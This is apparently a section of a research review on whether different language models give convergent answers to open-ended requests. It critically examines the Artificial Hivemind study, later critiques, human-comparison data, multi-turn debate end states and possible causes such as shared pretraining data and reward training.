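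### Similar answers to open-ended requests

When a request has no single right answer, researchers measure how similar the answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They used an embedding model to turn every answer into a vector, and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their vectors.

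When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models sometimes used identical wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a line of phone cases. In the paper's main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers seemed to form just two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver.

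Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a baseline, because any two relevant answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They measured the similarity of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. The lowest average similarities between different models in the original study are therefore no higher than one would expect from answers with different ideas.

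Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. An effect therefore remains when the stricter baseline is used. However, the 61% comes from repeated answers by a single model, so it is evidence that models repeat themselves, not that they agree with each other.

The data do not support the two clusters either. Of the 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, which is one dominant answer with a long tail of rare ones. Of the new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river. The agreement is still striking, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human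 habit.

Rewording the request made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and all five increased the spread of the embeddings on most measures. Among the answers that a labeling model could sort by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the share of answers it couldn't sort roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Prompting may change the wording more than the ideas. These results are only weak evidence against the threshold claim, since nobody outside the companies knows how much optimization pressure these models had undergone.

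Schaeffer and colleagues quote the original paper as saying that more general solutions are needed in training. The original paper's current text makes a milder claim, that methods applied when a model generates its answers are an important part of the solution.

### A comparison with people

Testing whether models agree unusually often requires human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used an existing dataset in which volunteers had written roughly three answers to each request. They compared these with 23 open models' answers to 390 requests in 13 languages.

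| Two answers from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different people | 0.657 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| The same model | 0.857 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. Using answers from several models, instead of repeated answers from one, closes about half of the gap in variety between one model and a group of people.

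The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. For repeated answers from one model, the gap remained even when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, or counted shared letter sequences instead of using embeddings. They did not repeat these checks for answers from different models, so length or a common chatbot style may account for part of the gap between 0.657 and 0.750. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study that partly addresses this concern. In it, Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers on standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after controlling for how the answers were structured.

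The part of the original claim that remains is that different models answer open-ended requests moderately more alike than different people do. Davey and colleagues also found that the gap for repeated answers was larger in languages where a model was more competent, which resembles the link between accuracy and shared errors. Part of the language result is trivial, because the smallest models sometimes wrote incoherent text outside English, and incoherent answers look varied.

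### Long conversations that end differently

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. Every model started from the same opening statement, but the conversations diverged from model to model, and a given model tended to end in its own characteristic way across topics. The pattern remained when the copies had no assigned sides, and runs with three random seeds ended similarly.

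The end states differed in style. Claude Haiku increasingly commented on the conversation itself, Grok remained argumentative, and Nemotron agreed with itself emphatically. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model rated agreement at 0.12 for Grok and 0.84 for Nemotron.

Ko and Geiping also report a separation score above 1 for every model, but this adds little, and the differences in style are better evidence that the models differ. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final answers by the spread of one model's final answers. That distance includes the spread of both models, so two models with identical sets of final answers would score 2. Four of the eight reported scores are below that.

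When two different models debated, their final answers were on average 24% closer together than when each debated its own copy. Claude Haiku shifted its partners' answers more than they shifted its own. A partner can therefore change a model's final answers without eliminating the difference between the two models.

Ko and Geiping call these end states attractor-like. Different topics and seeds lead a model to the same region, but the study did not test whether a conversation pushed out of that region would return once the model resumed talking with its own copy. The weights also stay fixed during a conversation, so the end states are behaviors that training has already produced, not solutions that it is still approaching. Even so, the results count against the broad claim that all commercial training recipes converge on the same behavior. If they did, long conversations should end in much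 the same way whichever model is talking.

### What could cause the agreement

At least five causes could make released models agree, and most of the observations fit more than one. Each cause suggests a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Common web data | Pretrain models on separate collections of human text and keep every later step the same |
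| Training on other models' outputs | Pretrain with and without model-written text |
| Similar preference data | Train copies of one model on preferences from different groups of raters |
| Questions with one tempting wrong answer | Give people the same questions, or replace the tempting option |
| Optimization pressure | Compare several models at matched points before, during and after reward training |

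*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) comes closest to the experiment on optimization pressure. It followed four open models through instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers), preference training and reinforcement learning. For most requests, a model's answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after instruction tuning. The later stages raised it only modestly, and the most repetitive requests stayed nearly the same. So reward training was not the main source of repetition in these models, although in theory its optimum can be very narrow. The study compared answers only within each model, so it did not measure whether different models grew more alike.

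Models agree to some extent even before instruction tuning. Fortier and colleagues asked three base models from different developers for metaphors, beginning the text with "Sure! Happy to help." The Llama model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. The answers varied more when the opening was plainer.

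This points toward pretraining data, but it doesn't show whether human text or chatbot text is responsible. Recent web data probably contain many chatbot answers, and an opening in a chatbot's voice could lead a base model to imitate them. Spiro offers some evidence for human text. Across five subject areas, the models' forecasting biases had a correlation of 0.87 with those of people before ChatGPT's release. However, this correlation is based on only five points and falls just short of conventional significance.

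Fine-tuning data can create new agreement between models if it repeats an answer often enough. When Fortier and colleagues included one example comparing time to a sandwich among nearly a thousand others, the Llama model still wrote about rivers. They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Yet in a further test, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it. If several developers use the same instruction data, their models could therefore end up often giving the same answers.

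There is less evidence on preference data. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, but these models differ from base models in much more than preference training. In the experiment by Fortier and colleagues, preference training had only a small effect, which suggests that it is not the main cause of repetition, at least in the two model families they tested.

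Models may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, which is hard to rule out without human results. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, models that missed a question tended to choose the same wrong option. Even in Amharic, where 14 models scored near chance, on average more than half of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. *ADAGE* attributes this agreement to shared weaknesses. But if ten models guess at random among three wrong options, the most popular one gets 49% of the guesses on average, so the Amharic result could be mostly chance.

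The multiple-choice format can also create patterns in models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examines which questions 24 models got right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with those letters when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unlikely to explain why the most accurate models agree.

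None of these studies separates all five causes. Fortier and colleagues can distinguish reward training from earlier stages, but not shared web data from text written by other models. A small experiment to separate those two seems feasible. It would pretrain several models on different text from before chatbots became common, pretrain matching ones with chatbot answers mixed in, and compare how often models within each set agree when they are wrong.
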